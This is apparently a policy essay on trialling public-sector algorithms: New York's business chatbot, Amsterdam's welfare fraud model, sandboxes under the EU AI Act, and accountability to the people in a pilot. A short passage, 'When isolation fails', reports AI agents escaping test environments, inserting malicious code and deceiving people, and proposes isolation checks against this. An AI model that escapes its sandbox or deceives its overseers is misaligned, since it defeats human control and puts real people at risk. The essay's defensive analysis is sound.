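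The two feedback figures differ so much because they use different totals. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions but left only 70 ratings, of which 50 were negative. Those 50 are about 2.3% of the questions and 71% of the ratings. The office treated everyone who left no rating as satisfied, while the Comptroller counted only people who felt strongly enough to click. Neither figure measures how many answers were wrong, which the office could have estimated by having a lawyer check a random sample.

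When the Comptroller asked for evidence of testing, the office provided a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary didn't have enough detail to show whether anyone had looked for inaccurate answers. The office also had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, closed the chatbot while looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap. In January 2026 he called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had read the earlier reporting and suggested it as a possible cut, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the chatbot was gone, and its page displayed the message "beta test has ended".

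### Why Amsterdam stopped sooner

The two projects cost roughly the same, and both systems performed badly in public use. One difference is that Amsterdam had written down beforehand that it wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias. These aims included no numerical targets, but they were clear enough for the city to see that more investigations meant failure. New York's technology office had a policy limiting page-loading times, but the audit mentions no comparable limit for false answers. Without one, officials could describe any result as a step towards a better chatbot.

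Amsterdam also knew how well its caseworkers did the same job, so even an imperfect comparison with past results showed that the model offered little improvement. New York's officials compared their chatbot with MapQuest. They could instead have put the same 100 legal questions to the chatbot and to the staff who advise businesses.

Amsterdam's pilot also put far fewer people at risk. It covered a few months of applications, and employees checked each flag before investigating. New York's chatbot gave its answers directly to the public, and the total number of answers grew each month it stayed online. If the Comptroller's accuracy figures for August 2025 also held in July, between 160 and 330 of the 2,200 questions in those two months did not get an accurate answer.

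In both cities, someone had the power to stop the system. Adams could have closed the chatbot as easily as Mamdani did, but he had promoted it himself, and closing it would have meant admitting a mistake. For Groot Wassink, continuing with an apparently biased welfare algorithm after the childcare scandal was a greater political risk than giving it up. The difference between the two cities may therefore owe as much to politics as to the design of their trials. An independent body with the power to end a trial would be less influenced by whether the decision would embarrass the city's leaders.

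Publication helped in both cities. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how Amsterdam handed over its code and documents as soon as the journalists asked. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their own tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals. This method requires trust, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, it let the journalists find the bias against parents that the city had missed. In New York, outsiders had to discover the faults by questioning the chatbot. Their work contributed to its closure, but only after an election.

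Amsterdam's openness also has gaps. The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, does not mention that the pilot failed and still states that the model selects applications better than a staff member can.

### Should Smart Check have been tested at all?

Smart Check can be seen as proof that trials work. Amsterdam had a plausible idea, tested it on past applications, corrected a fault, tried it on a limited scale and gave it up when the results were poor. Australia's Department of Human Services, by contrast, launched Robodebt despite its bad results. Amsterdam also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which it might never have done without the trial. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, argues that any solution will require trial and error, and that mistakes are unavoidable.

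The Participation Council drew the opposite conclusion. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, was not surprised by the result, since the council had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate. On this view, the city spent years and half a million euros confirming a danger the council had already warned it about. The city also used the model on people applying for welfare, who were in a poor position to refuse, which raises the accountability question of whether they should have had a choice.

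One part of this objection, that the model would be biased, was a prediction that could be tested. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that examining the categories used by a similar algorithm in Rotterdam could have revealed its biases, which disproportionately affected migrant mothers, before it was introduced. That may well be true of Rotterdam, but Amsterdam's developers had already removed the most suspicious variables, and the model in the pilot was biased against Dutch nationals. The history of Dutch welfare algorithms would have led people to expect the opposite. The critics were right that the model would treat groups unequally, but a test was needed to find out which groups it would disadvantage.

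No test result could settle the claim that the algorithm was disproportionate. If only 3% of applications are fraudulent, critics can reasonably object to scoring all of them, however accurate the scores. The city could answer that caseworkers already read every application for the same purpose, and that the model used information the city already held. But this answer doesn't justify the investigations, and the council had long considered the existing system discriminatory too.

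De Zwart's deepest objection was that a government should not use other people's past behaviour to predict what an individual will do. This is also an objection of principle, so the trial was irrelevant to it and a more accurate model would not answer it.

Elected politicians should therefore have decided these questions before the pilot, but in Amsterdam they didn't. The city accepted part of this criticism in October 2023, after the pilot had ended. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local audit office, the mayor and aldermen rejected a ban on algorithms as undesirable and unnecessary. But they agreed that high-risk algorithms should need their approval, and promised to discuss with the city council how far bias could be excluded.

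The city also used different standards for starting and stopping. It justified the pilot because the model seemed fairer than the caseworkers, but ended the project because, according to openresearch.amsterdam, it could not rule out discrimination with certainty. No trial could have met that condition. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely, and that one can really establish it only after it has occurred. If the city required certainty, the Participation Council was right and the city should have refused the project at the outset. A trial made sense if the model only had to do better than the caseworkers, but the city needed to compare the two properly before anyone could say which was fairer.

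Before a trial, a city can ask what result would persuade it to adopt the system. If no result would, the trial puts people at risk for nothing. New York could easily have answered, since almost everyone would welcome a chatbot that gave correct legal information. That made its chatbot a good candidate for a trial, which the city could have run with its own staff before any business owner saw an answer.

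A system's purpose also affects how much its mistakes matter. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a system could also be biased, and the people it missed would go without help. But someone it wrongly selected would receive an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.

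## Sandboxes for public-sector systems

New York could have caught many of its chatbot's false answers in a closed test with its own staff. Amsterdam tested its welfare model carefully, but only the city's own officials and a consulting firm approved it. People use the word "sandbox" both for technical isolation, which would address New York's problem, and for outside supervision, which would address Amsterdam's.

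### Supervision, isolation or both

| | Regulatory sandbox | Operational sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A regulator, such as a data protection authority | The agency, its supplier or a technical institute |
| Main protection | Someone outside the agency supervises the test | The system cannot reach live services |
| A question it can answer for a benefits office | May we train software on old claims? | Does the software misread payslips from people with two jobs? |
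| Effect on the public | Possible, if the test includes real cases | None, as long as the isolation holds |

Some regulatory sandboxes consist mainly of meetings in which the regulator's lawyers and the agency's lawyers work through a planned system, and they may need no special computers. An operational sandbox can run without a regulator's involvement, so a system may pass every technical test there and still be unlawful.

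A hybrid sandbox combines the two. In the one run by the Swiss canton of Zurich, officials help settle legal questions and also supply data. The Datasphere Initiative (2026), an organisation that studies the use of data across borders, covers operational and hybrid sandboxes together in a report on how businesses use them. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, uses "hybrid" differently in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, to mean a sandbox that is partly physical and partly digital.

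### Testing a city chatbot behind closed doors

Suppose a city wants to test a chatbot like New York's in an operational sandbox. Its engineers set up a copy that can read the official web pages but has no access to residents' records or live services. Lawyers and the staff who advise businesses write 200 questions and agree on the correct answers. Some questions repeat others in different words, or in the English of someone still learning the language.

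The testers then put each question to the chatbot 20 times. If the chatbot gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single attempt has a 90% chance of missing the fault, while 20 attempts have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). One lawyer, spending a minute on each answer, can mark all 4,000 in about 67 hours, a small expense for a project that cost New York about half a million dollars. The city can reuse the questions whenever the supplier changes the model.

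The sandbox cannot show what residents will ask, and lawyers tend to write the questions that lawyers think of, so the city should add real questions from its telephone helpline, with names removed. The city still needs a pilot to learn whether a landlord would act on a wrong answer, but it can first fix the faults its own staff found.

### The financial origins of supervised testing

In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) traces regulatory sandboxes to British rules for financial technology in 2016. That year the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms in Britain, began letting selected companies try new products on a limited number of customers. It could give a firm a restricted licence, advise it on how the rules applied, or waive some of the authority's own rules during the test. Regulators in transport,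 energy, telecommunications and health later set up sandboxes too.

A regulatory sandbox works differently when the participant is a public agency. Benefit claimants cannot go elsewhere, unlike customers trying a payment app. The Financial Conduct Authority could also waive rules because it had written them, whereas a data protection authority did not write the social security statute and cannot suspend a claimant's rights under it. Suspending them would require an experimental clause or some other act of the legislature.

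### One test from application to exit

The *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) is a guide for regulators. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on policy, developed it with Croatia's economy ministry. To illustrate the toolkit's stages, suppose a city has software that reads payslips and calculates income for housing benefit.

1. **Deciding whether to use a sandbox.** The regulator checks that a sandbox would be legal and would suit the problem. If a lawyer can answer the city's question by reading the statute, nobody needs a sandbox.
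2. **Application.** The city explains what is new about the software, how the public would benefit and which rule stands in the way. It submits a test plan with objectives, success criteria and ways to reduce the risks.
3. **Design and consultation.** The regulator works out who has a stake in the test, what data to collect and what could go wrong. It then consults more widely, in this case with tenants and benefit advisers among others.
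4. **Agreement.** The two sides settle how long the test will last, who is responsible for what, which indicators to measure, how often to meet and how the test will end. They might agree on 2,000 claims over three months, with a caseworker recalculating every income before any payment goes out.
5. **Supervised testing.** The city runs the software and reports to the regulator, which watches the risks and can ask for changes.
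6. **Evaluation.** The regulator produces a comprehensive report on what happened.
7. **Exit.** The city puts the software into service, changes it and tests again, or gives it up. If the software works but the law is in the way, the regulator can recommend that the government change the law.

This order applies when an innovator approaches the regulator. A regulator that wants to try out a new rule first designs the sandbox and consults on it, then invites applications.

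The sixth stage deserves more attention than it usually gets, because if the city and the regulator agree only on indicators such as processing time, the software can meet all of them while underpaying people with irregular shifts. In the example, they could agree to end the test if more than 20 of the 2,000 incomes are wrong by over €50 a month, and to report errors separately for people with more than one job.

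The entry conditions also leave out some of the systems that most need supervision. The OECD recommends that participants offer something sufficiently innovative, beyond what the market already provides. This condition makes sense for a regulator who wants to learn about new technology, but it would probably have excluded Robodebt, whose averaging was simple arithmetic. A sandbox limited to AI would have excluded Robodebt too, because the system's central calculation was a fixed rule.

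### Help, fines and liability under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires member states to set up sandboxes, but participation in them is voluntary. Article 57 describes what the national authority must do, Article 58 deals with admission and procedure, and Article 59 covers the reuse of personal data.

The authority gives guidance, supervises the test and helps the participant identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It can suspend or end the test if there is no effective way to reduce a serious risk. Afterwards it writes an exit report, which the participant can use as evidence that its system complies with the Act. The bodies that check compliance must take this report "positively into account". But the public may never see it, because Article 57 allows publication only if the participant and the authority both agree.

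A city can take part in a sandbox if it develops a system itself, or it can join its supplier's application. Under the draft rules described in The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, only systems not yet on the market would qualify, so New York's chatbot would have been ineligible once it went live. Small firms can take part free of charge, but the Act does not guarantee the same for small towns.

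A sandbox participant that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for breaches during the test. The protection extends to other laws only if the authority responsible for them actively helped supervise the test and gave guidance. For example, if the data protection authority was not involved, it could still fine a city for misusing claimants' records. The protection may matter little to public bodies, since each member state decides whether and how far the Act's fines apply to them.

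**Liability.** Participants are still liable for damage their tests cause to other people. If the payslip software wrongly cut a tenant's benefit and she lost her home, the city could not use its place in the sandbox as a defence. Whether she received compensation would depend on national law. This liability is one of the Act's better protections for the public, because without it the tenant would bear the loss from a test she had not asked to join. The Regulatory Review reports criticism that it may deter developers from taking part.

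**Personal data.** Article 59 lets a participant reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of several listed areas, including the quality and efficiency of public services. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), an overview by an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, summarises the main safeguards: the data must be necessary, be kept secure, not be shared with outsiders, and be deleted after use. The participant must also document its work, and a summary of the project is normally made public.

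Under Article 59, a benefits office may use personal data only where anonymous or artificial data would not be enough to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The processing must also not lead to decisions that affect the people in the data. The office could therefore rely on Article 59 to train a system on old claims or run a comparison in shadow mode, but it would need another legal basis for a pilot that used the same records to decide who gets a benefit.

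### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Act originally required each member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadline to 2 August 2027. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states had provisionally agreed on this date in May. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline.

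The number of operational sandboxes is less clear. The Regulatory Review counts one among the 27 member states at the time of the May agreement. Marcelin gives the same number, citing an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, and identifies the country as Spain. In August 2025, five other states were setting up a sandbox, four had announced plans, and 16 had not said what they would do. However, the Future of Life Institute had already described Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025. The sources probably use different definitions, because Denmark's sandbox began in 2024 as a scheme offering advice, mainly on data protection, before the Act's sandbox rules applied. The last published figure for sandboxes under the Act is therefore one, but it rests on old information and may now be too low.

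The Omnibus made other changes as well:

- The AI Office, the European Commission's own AI regulator, may open a sandbox at EU level. It would mainly serve companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system based on it, so a city with its own chatbot on someone else's model would normally go to the national authority.
- A test under real conditions no longer needs a separate plan if it takes place in a sandbox, since the sandbox plan must include it.
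- The Commission must set detailed rules for how data protection authorities take part.

It left Article 59 alone.

In December 2025 the Commission published draft rules for running the sandboxes, but Marcelin noted in April 2026 that it had not yet adopted them. National authorities therefore had to hire staff and design procedures without knowing the final requirements. This is a good reason for a delay, but the delay may leave most public bodies in the EU without such a sandbox to apply to for another year.

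In December, the member states adopted common principles for sandboxes in all fields, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles call for clear rules on liability, an exit strategy, and procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm. They are a non-binding recommendation. Still, Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for them as more than administrative coordination and calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

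### NAV and the sick-leave model

Norway offers an example of how a regulatory sandbox can help a welfare agency. The Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) follows up with people on long-term sick leave. It generally has to hold a meeting with the employee and the employer within 26 weeks, unless a meeting is clearly unnecessary. Advisers must decide whether to hold one some weeks in advance, when they cannot know who will soon be back at work, and NAV believed they were calling too many needless meetings. It wanted to help them decide by using a machine learning model to predict the length of each absence.

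In 2021 NAV took this project into the sandbox run by Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. The sandbox offered advice but did not relax any rules. NAV and Datatilsynet examined whether NAV had a legal basis for the model, whether the model would treat people fairly, and how to explain its predictions to advisers and to the people on sick leave.

In the 2022 exit report, Datatilsynet considered the use of the model separately from its development. NAV had a legal basis for using AI to support its decisions about meetings. It was less certain that NAV could use personal data to train the model.

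The distinction between training a model and using it follows from data protection law, even though a public body cannot use a model until someone has trained it. The body needs a legal basis for each purpose, and the more a use intrudes on people's privacy, the clearer that basis has to be. An adviser who looks at a sick employee's file to decide whether to call a meeting is handling that employee's case. Training a model uses the files of many people whose cases are closed. They gain nothing from it, and they gave NAV their details for another reason.

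NAV didn't get the clear permission it might have hoped for, but the result was still useful because it showed that the doubt could be removed by a clearer statute rather than better software. NAV therefore knew whom to ask. The regulator's opinion was published, so other agencies with similar plans could read it. Publication also made the doubt much harder to hide than in Robodebt, where officials responded to legal doubts by taking the word "averaging" out of the papers.

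NAV could perhaps have obtained the same opinion without a sandbox, by asking the authority for advice in the usual way. The sandbox also gave it time with the regulator's staff and produced a public report. It did not establish whether the predictions would reduce needless meetings or help anyone return to work. Establishing that would have required one of the trial designs described earlier.

Article 59 of the AI Act partly addresses the gap that Datatilsynet found. It could give an agency a legal basis for training a model inside a sandbox. But patterns of illness and work change, so a model trained on old absences needs retraining on new data from time to time. Article 59 does not cover retraining after the agency has left the sandbox, so the agency still needs a basis in ordinary law.

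### Does supervision protect the public?

Supporters argue that a regulator who sees a system early can prevent harm that would otherwise be discovered only through complaints. The NAV case fits this argument, but critics doubt that it holds in general.

Regulators may become advocates for the participants in their sandboxes. A regulator selects a project, spends months on it and may announce it in a press release, so a failure would embarrass both sides. The AI Act adds to this pressure by making faster market access an official aim of its sandboxes. In the public sector, the regulator and the agency may also answer to the same government, which may already be counting on savings from the project.

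Defenders can reply that regulators who don't work closely with participants know too little to supervise them well. Robodebt partly supports this argument, because the Ombudsman cleared the scheme in 2017 after officials gave a false account of the legal advice. The Ombudsman was not running a sandbox, but a sandbox regulator who relied on a participant's briefings could be misled in the same way. Working closely with a participant helps only if the regulator can see the original records. It would also help if the staff who advise a participant did not later check whether its system complies with the law.

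Sandboxes also have few places. In the first two rounds of the British financial sandbox, the authority accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied, according to its 2017 report on the lessons learned. Spain's AI sandbox began with 12 systems. Even a small country has far more automated decision systems than that, so sandboxes cannot be the main way to protect people from them. They can still help councils that never took part, because the Spanish authority used its early experience to publish guidelines in December 2025 that any council can follow.

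Selective admission affects the results. A large agency with its own lawyers can write a convincing application, while a small municipality may have no one to write one, although its residents need protection just as much. The European Commission's draft rules call for transparent criteria and a fair process, which would prevent favouritism but would not help the municipality prepare its application. Marcelin adds that AI providers might choose the countries with the least strict sandboxes. Although a city cannot choose its country, its supplier can, and may then present the exit report to the city as proof of quality.

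Selection also distorts the evidence of success. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies which completed testing in the British sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 20 are strong and will raise £5 million each, while the other 80 will raise £0.5 million each, whether or not they enter the sandbox. If the regulator admits 20 firms and 16 of them are strong, the participants will raise £4.1 million on average and the rest about £0.73 million. The participants raise more than five times as much, although the sandbox has not changed how much any firm raises.

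A more careful comparison gives a much smaller effect. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) compared firms before and after they entered the British sandbox with firms that had not entered. Entry was associated with a rise of about 15% in the capital a firm raised over the next two years. This is good evidence that the sandbox helped firms. But investors may simply value a regulator's approval, and the amount raised does not measure whether customers were safer.

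According to the Future of Life Institute, authorisation took 40% less time for participants in the British sandbox. The figure would be the same whether the regulator had already done the checks during the test, which benefits the public, or had checked less, which leaves the public worse off.

For public services, the useful evidence would be the number of faults found before launch and of wrong decisions and successful appeals afterwards, compared with similar systems that had no supervision. Defenders of sandboxes rightly point out that harm that never happened is hard to count, but the shortage of places makes a fair comparison possible. If 30 qualified agencies apply for 12 places, the regulator can draw lots and compare the two groups a few years later. A sample of 30 agencies would reveal only a large effect, so several countries would have to pool their results. The joint guidance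 on evaluating sandboxes requested in the recommendation of December 2026 could include this method.

### When isolation fails

An operational sandbox protects the public only while it is isolated. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, cited cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people. She called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

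Isolation can fail with ordinary software too. If engineers copy a live system into a sandbox and forget to change its mail settings, a test run could send real claimants letters about made-up debts. An agent that can carry out several steps by itself adds to the danger because it may use a connection that nobody knew was there. Telling the agent that the test is a simulation leaves that connection open and may give it less reason to be careful.

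An agency can lower the risk with routine precautions. The test copy should have no passwords for live systems, and its network should block all outgoing connections except those on a short list. Before the test begins, someone from outside the project should try to reach a live service from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails. The agency should repeat this check after every change to the network. It should also give a named person the power to switch the test off.

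Starting with invented claimants at nonexistent addresses also helps, because if the isolation fails, no real person gets a letter and no real record leaks. Data reused under Article 59 lacks this safeguard because the records belong to real people. The article requires the participant to keep them in a separate, isolated and protected environment, so the agency could break the law by forgetting a connection, even if nothing leaked.

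## Accountability to the people in a trial

A test in an isolated sandbox need not affect anyone's benefits, but a pilot involves decisions about real applicants. Suppose Mira and Jonas apply to the same office for housing support in the same week. They have the same rent, savings and irregular wages from shift work. The office is running a six-month pilot and draws lots to decide how to assess each application. Jonas's application goes to a caseworker, who grants him €300 a month. Mira's goes to the trial system, which the supplier updates every Monday, and she is refused.

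### What accountability requires

Politicians often use "accountability" as a general word for open and decent government. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it more narrowly as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. In Mira's case, the actor is the housing office, and the forum that matters most to her is the appeal tribunal.

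This definition excludes transparency and participation, which are often mistaken for accountability. If the office publishes the system's code, that helps a forum but doesn't oblige anyone to examine the code or answer for it. Tenants invited to a workshop before the pilot can influence the plan, but the office doesn't have to justify its conduct to them afterwards.

Bovens also points out that public bodies answer to many forums with different standards. An auditor might praise the housing pilot for saving money while a tribunal finds that it unlawfully refused Mira. A trial can therefore make an office more accountable to one forum and less so to another.

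### Do trials make government more accountable?

The argument that they do runs as follows:

1. A trial exposes fewer people to a faulty system than a full launch does.
2. The office can reverse its errors, because the old process is still running.
3. The trial produces evidence before the office commits itself.
4. A forum can judge the office better when it has evidence and the office can still change course.
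5. Trials therefore increase accountability.

The first premise is true, but it concerns harm more than accountability, and a small trial can be harder to oversee. Suppose the trial system handles 2,600 applications and wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 52 people, and one in ten of those people appeals. Five appeals before five different tribunal members look like unrelated mistakes. A national system with 500,000 applications and the same error and appeal rates would produce 1,000 appeals, which would be hard for an ombudsman to miss. Somebody therefore has to look for patterns in a small trial, because complaints alone won't reveal them.

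The second premise holds for the office but not always for the applicant. The office can quickly switch the system off and pay Mira what it owes her, but if she has already lost her flat, she may not get it back. The third premise holds only if the evidence reaches a forum. In Robodebt, officials drafted a brief on the pilot's poor results, but it never reached the head of the department.

The opposing argument starts from the people in the trial:

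1. The trial exposes people to a risk they did not choose.
2. It treats like cases differently.
3. It spreads responsibility across the agency, the laboratory that evaluates the system and the supplier that builds it.
4. People in this position find it harder to get an explanation or a remedy.
5. Trials therefore weaken accountability.

Mira did not choose to be in the trial, but a full launch gives people no more choice, and Jonas did not choose his caseworker either. A trial differs from a launch because Mira bears a risk partly so that the office can learn something useful to others. People in medical research also bear risks partly for the benefit of others, but they have protections that she lacks.

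Both arguments can be right about the same pilot because they concern different forums. A well-run trial gives auditors and elected politicians better evidence for deciding whether to buy the system, but it does not by itself help Mira get an answer.

### Who has to explain the refusal

Several people contributed to Mira's refusal. A manager approved the pilot, a university laboratory designed the test, an engineer at the supplier changed the software on Monday, and a caseworker may have signed the letter. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it:

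- It can hold the organisation as a whole to account.
- It can hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below.
- It can hold any member responsible for what the group did.
- It can judge each person on his or her own contribution.

Judging individuals is the fairest way to assign blame, but Mira would have to find out what happened inside three organisations. Holding the whole office to account suits her better. The office legally made the decision, so it should explain it, whoever wrote the software. It can then work out with the supplier and the laboratory who was at fault.

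Many pilots put the responsibility on the staff who use the software. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a pilot at four British planning authorities in which software suggests what personal information to remove from documents. An operator confirms each suggestion and remains legally accountable. This is reasonable when the operator can see whether a page contains a phone number. A housing caseworker who sees only a score or a recommendation has much less to check. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that officials may follow a computer's advice to reduce their responsibility. The office can then hold the caseworker responsible for a decision that the caseworker blames on the computer.

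The office can explain the refusal only if the supplier tells it what the software did. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in public-sector AI in Britain. One described councils as "at the mercy of vendors" when they ask for changes. The participants came largely from professional networks, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is. An office can protect itself by signing a contract, before the pilot starts, that requires the supplier to help with appeals.

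Mira also needs an explanation specific enough to dispute. If she is told "We counted your income as €1,900 a month, and the limit is €1,800", she can produce payslips that show €1,700, whereas "Your application scored 0.41" gives her nothing to dispute. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) treats explanations as legal instruments that affect whether people can contest a decision. It proposes translating a statute's requirements into formal rules and checking each explanation against them. This check could catch a letter that gives no legal ground for a refusal, but a letter that passes might still contain the wrong income.

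In many countries Mira might not even learn that software was involved. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems, and only 28 have independent bodies to oversee AI.

### Which version the tribunal should examine

Suppose the system refused Mira in week 6 of the pilot and the tribunal hears her appeal in week 14. The supplier has updated the software eight times since the refusal. If the office demonstrates the current version at the hearing, the tribunal will not see the version that assessed her.

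The tribunal may not need any version of the software. If the law grants support to everyone below a certain income, the tribunal can work out Mira's income from her payslips and decide the case itself. This is the quickest remedy for her, and it works even if nobody understands the software.

The week 6 version matters when the question is how the office reached its decision. Mira might argue that the system treats shift workers unfairly, or the law might give the office some discretion that it has to exercise properly. In either case, the tribunal needs the software as it stood that week, the data it received about her and the threshold in force. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends that public agencies keep enough documentation for independent reviewers to trace updates, including documentation of the institution's decision rules. These rules matter because an office can change who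 gets refused by moving a threshold, without changing the model.

A record of versions also helps people who never appealed. If in week 4 the supplier introduced a fault in how the system reads shift pay, and corrected it in week 9, the office can find everyone it refused in between and reassess them. The office can also run the current version on Mira's old file. If that version grants her support, the office has good reason to review the earlier refusals. If it still refuses her, both versions may have the same fault.

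Records of the official system will not show what staff do outside it. Participants told Lyu and colleagues that some council employees secretly paste case notes into ChatGPT, and one reported that a council's traffic to the site came from well over a thousand users a month. If a caseworker had used ChatGPT to summarise Jonas's file, the pilot would be comparing two kinds of software without anyone knowing.

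### Is the difference in treatment justified?

Mira and Jonas received different procedures and different results. The office needs a separate justification for each.

Courts have accepted that governments may treat similar cases differently while they try something out. In the Arcelor case, a steelmaker objected that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel but not chemicals or non-ferrous metals such as aluminium. The European Court of Justice rejected the complaint. The court held that a difference in treatment is justified if it rests on an objective and reasonable criterion, serves a legally permitted aim and is proportionate to that aim, according to InforMEA, a portal on environmental law. Advocate General Maduro, who advised the court, considered some difference in treatment inherent in any experiment.

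Steelmakers can absorb the cost of an imperfect scheme more easily than a tenant can absorb a lost month's rent, so proportionality is harder to show in Mira's case. Governments have also set more specific conditions. In 1993 France's Constitutional Council accepted unequal treatment in experiments as long as the law precisely defined their nature and scope, the cases in which they could take place, and how their evaluation would lead to keeping, changing or abandoning them. Finlex's *Guide for drafters of legislation enabling experimentation projects in society*, which advises Finnish officials, lists seven conditions:

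- The experiment has an acceptable objective.
- An act of parliament contains any rules that depart from other legislation.
- The legislation is proportionate.
- The act specifies the participants or the area.
- The selection does not discriminate.
- The rules apply only for the short time needed.
- Someone has properly organised the evaluation of the results.

A software pilot may not need its own law. Ranchordás (2021) explains in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* that a public body needs no explicit permission to experiment if it already has the power to carry out a law in different ways. The housing office can probably choose whether staff or software reads payslips first, but it cannot set a different income limit for the people in the pilot.

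Ranchordás's most important argument is that the knowledge gained from an experiment is what justifies treating people unequally. A badly designed experiment produces little knowledge, so the unequal treatment becomes disproportionate. On this view, the lack of a comparison group in a pilot is a legal problem as well as a scientific one.

The weekly updates make Mira's pilot vulnerable to this argument. If a single unchanged version had made all 2,600 decisions, and reviewers had checked them all and found no errors, its true error rate would probably be below 0.12%. But the pilot has used 26 weekly versions, which made only 100 decisions each. The office would buy the last version, and even if reviewers found no errors in its 100 decisions, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The office has therefore put 2,600 people through the trial and learned little about the product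 it is considering.

Courts have not consistently enforced the standard that Ranchordás proposes. In 2012 the Netherlands let dentists set their own prices as an experiment. It did so across the whole country, which left no comparison group, and ended the experiment early under political pressure. The dentists' association failed in court and then complained to the national ombudsman. Ranchordás also criticises an experiment that gave doctoral candidates scholarships instead of employment contracts. Only the University of Groningen, where she was then a professor, took part. The candidates felt unfairly treated, and the design could not show whether the scholarships had improved anything. These cases support her view that poor design wastes the sacrifices participants make, but they don't show that a judge would strike down a poorly designed pilot.

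The difference in results is harder to defend. If the law bases entitlement only on income and rent, either Mira's refusal or Jonas's grant is wrong. Drawing lots can justify sending her application to the software, but not withholding €300 a month if she is entitled to it. However, the mistake may be in Jonas's favour. EU law does not let people claim a benefit merely because someone else received it unlawfully, so Mira cannot win just by pointing to his grant.

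The office should also find out how consistent its caseworkers are, for example by having two of them assess the same 200 files independently. If they disagree on 5% of the files, and the system disagrees with a caseworker on 6%, the trial has added little to the inequality that already existed. If the system disagrees on 20%, the draw affects the decisions of many more people.

### Sunset clauses

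A sunset clause ends a law or a permission on a set date unless someone renews it. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that public bodies could adopt such clauses for AI that makes decisions about people. The advantage is that officials would then have to make a decision to keep a system running. New York's chatbot had no end date, so officials could keep it online by doing nothing.

*A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) distinguishes clauses that take effect on a set date from those that take effect when a condition is met, and classifies the conditional ones mainly by how much legal certainty they offer. If the housing pilot ends on 30 June, Mira knows which process will handle an application she makes in July. If it ends when the error rate falls below 2%, she cannot know, and the office that measures the errors also controls the end date. An office could combine the two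 by setting a final date and allowing the pilot to end earlier if it does badly.

Sunset clauses also make it easier to start an experiment, because opponents are more willing to accept a measure that will expire. This can harm the people in the trial if the measure doesn't expire as promised. Ranchordás reports that some Dutch experiments became permanent even though their results were clearly negative. An expiry date also doesn't undo decisions already made, so Mira's refusal would stand after 30 June unless somebody reopened it.

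### What carries over from clinical research

Medical researchers have long experience of exposing some people to risk for the benefit of others. Finlex's guide says that pilots and experimental schemes do not differ in essence from other high-quality research and must follow the same ethical principles. Four of the main protections in clinical trials could apply to Mira as follows:

| Protection | In a clinical trial | In the housing pilot |
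|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | An independent committee examines the plan before anyone takes part | Carries over, if the committee includes someone who knows benefit law |
| Consent | Participants agree after an explanation and may leave at any time | Carries over only if applicants can choose a caseworker instead |
| Stopping rules | The plan sets limits, and in larger trials an independent committee often monitors the results | Carries over, if the software stays the same long enough to judge |
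| Compensation | The organisation behind the trial generally covers injuries it causes | Carries over easily for lost payments, less easily for a lost home |

Consent is the most difficult part of accountability to the people in a trial. Mira cannot reasonably decline housing support, but she could decline the software if the office let her choose a caseworker without waiting longer. If the software takes two days and a caseworker takes six weeks, someone whose rent is due on Friday has no real choice.

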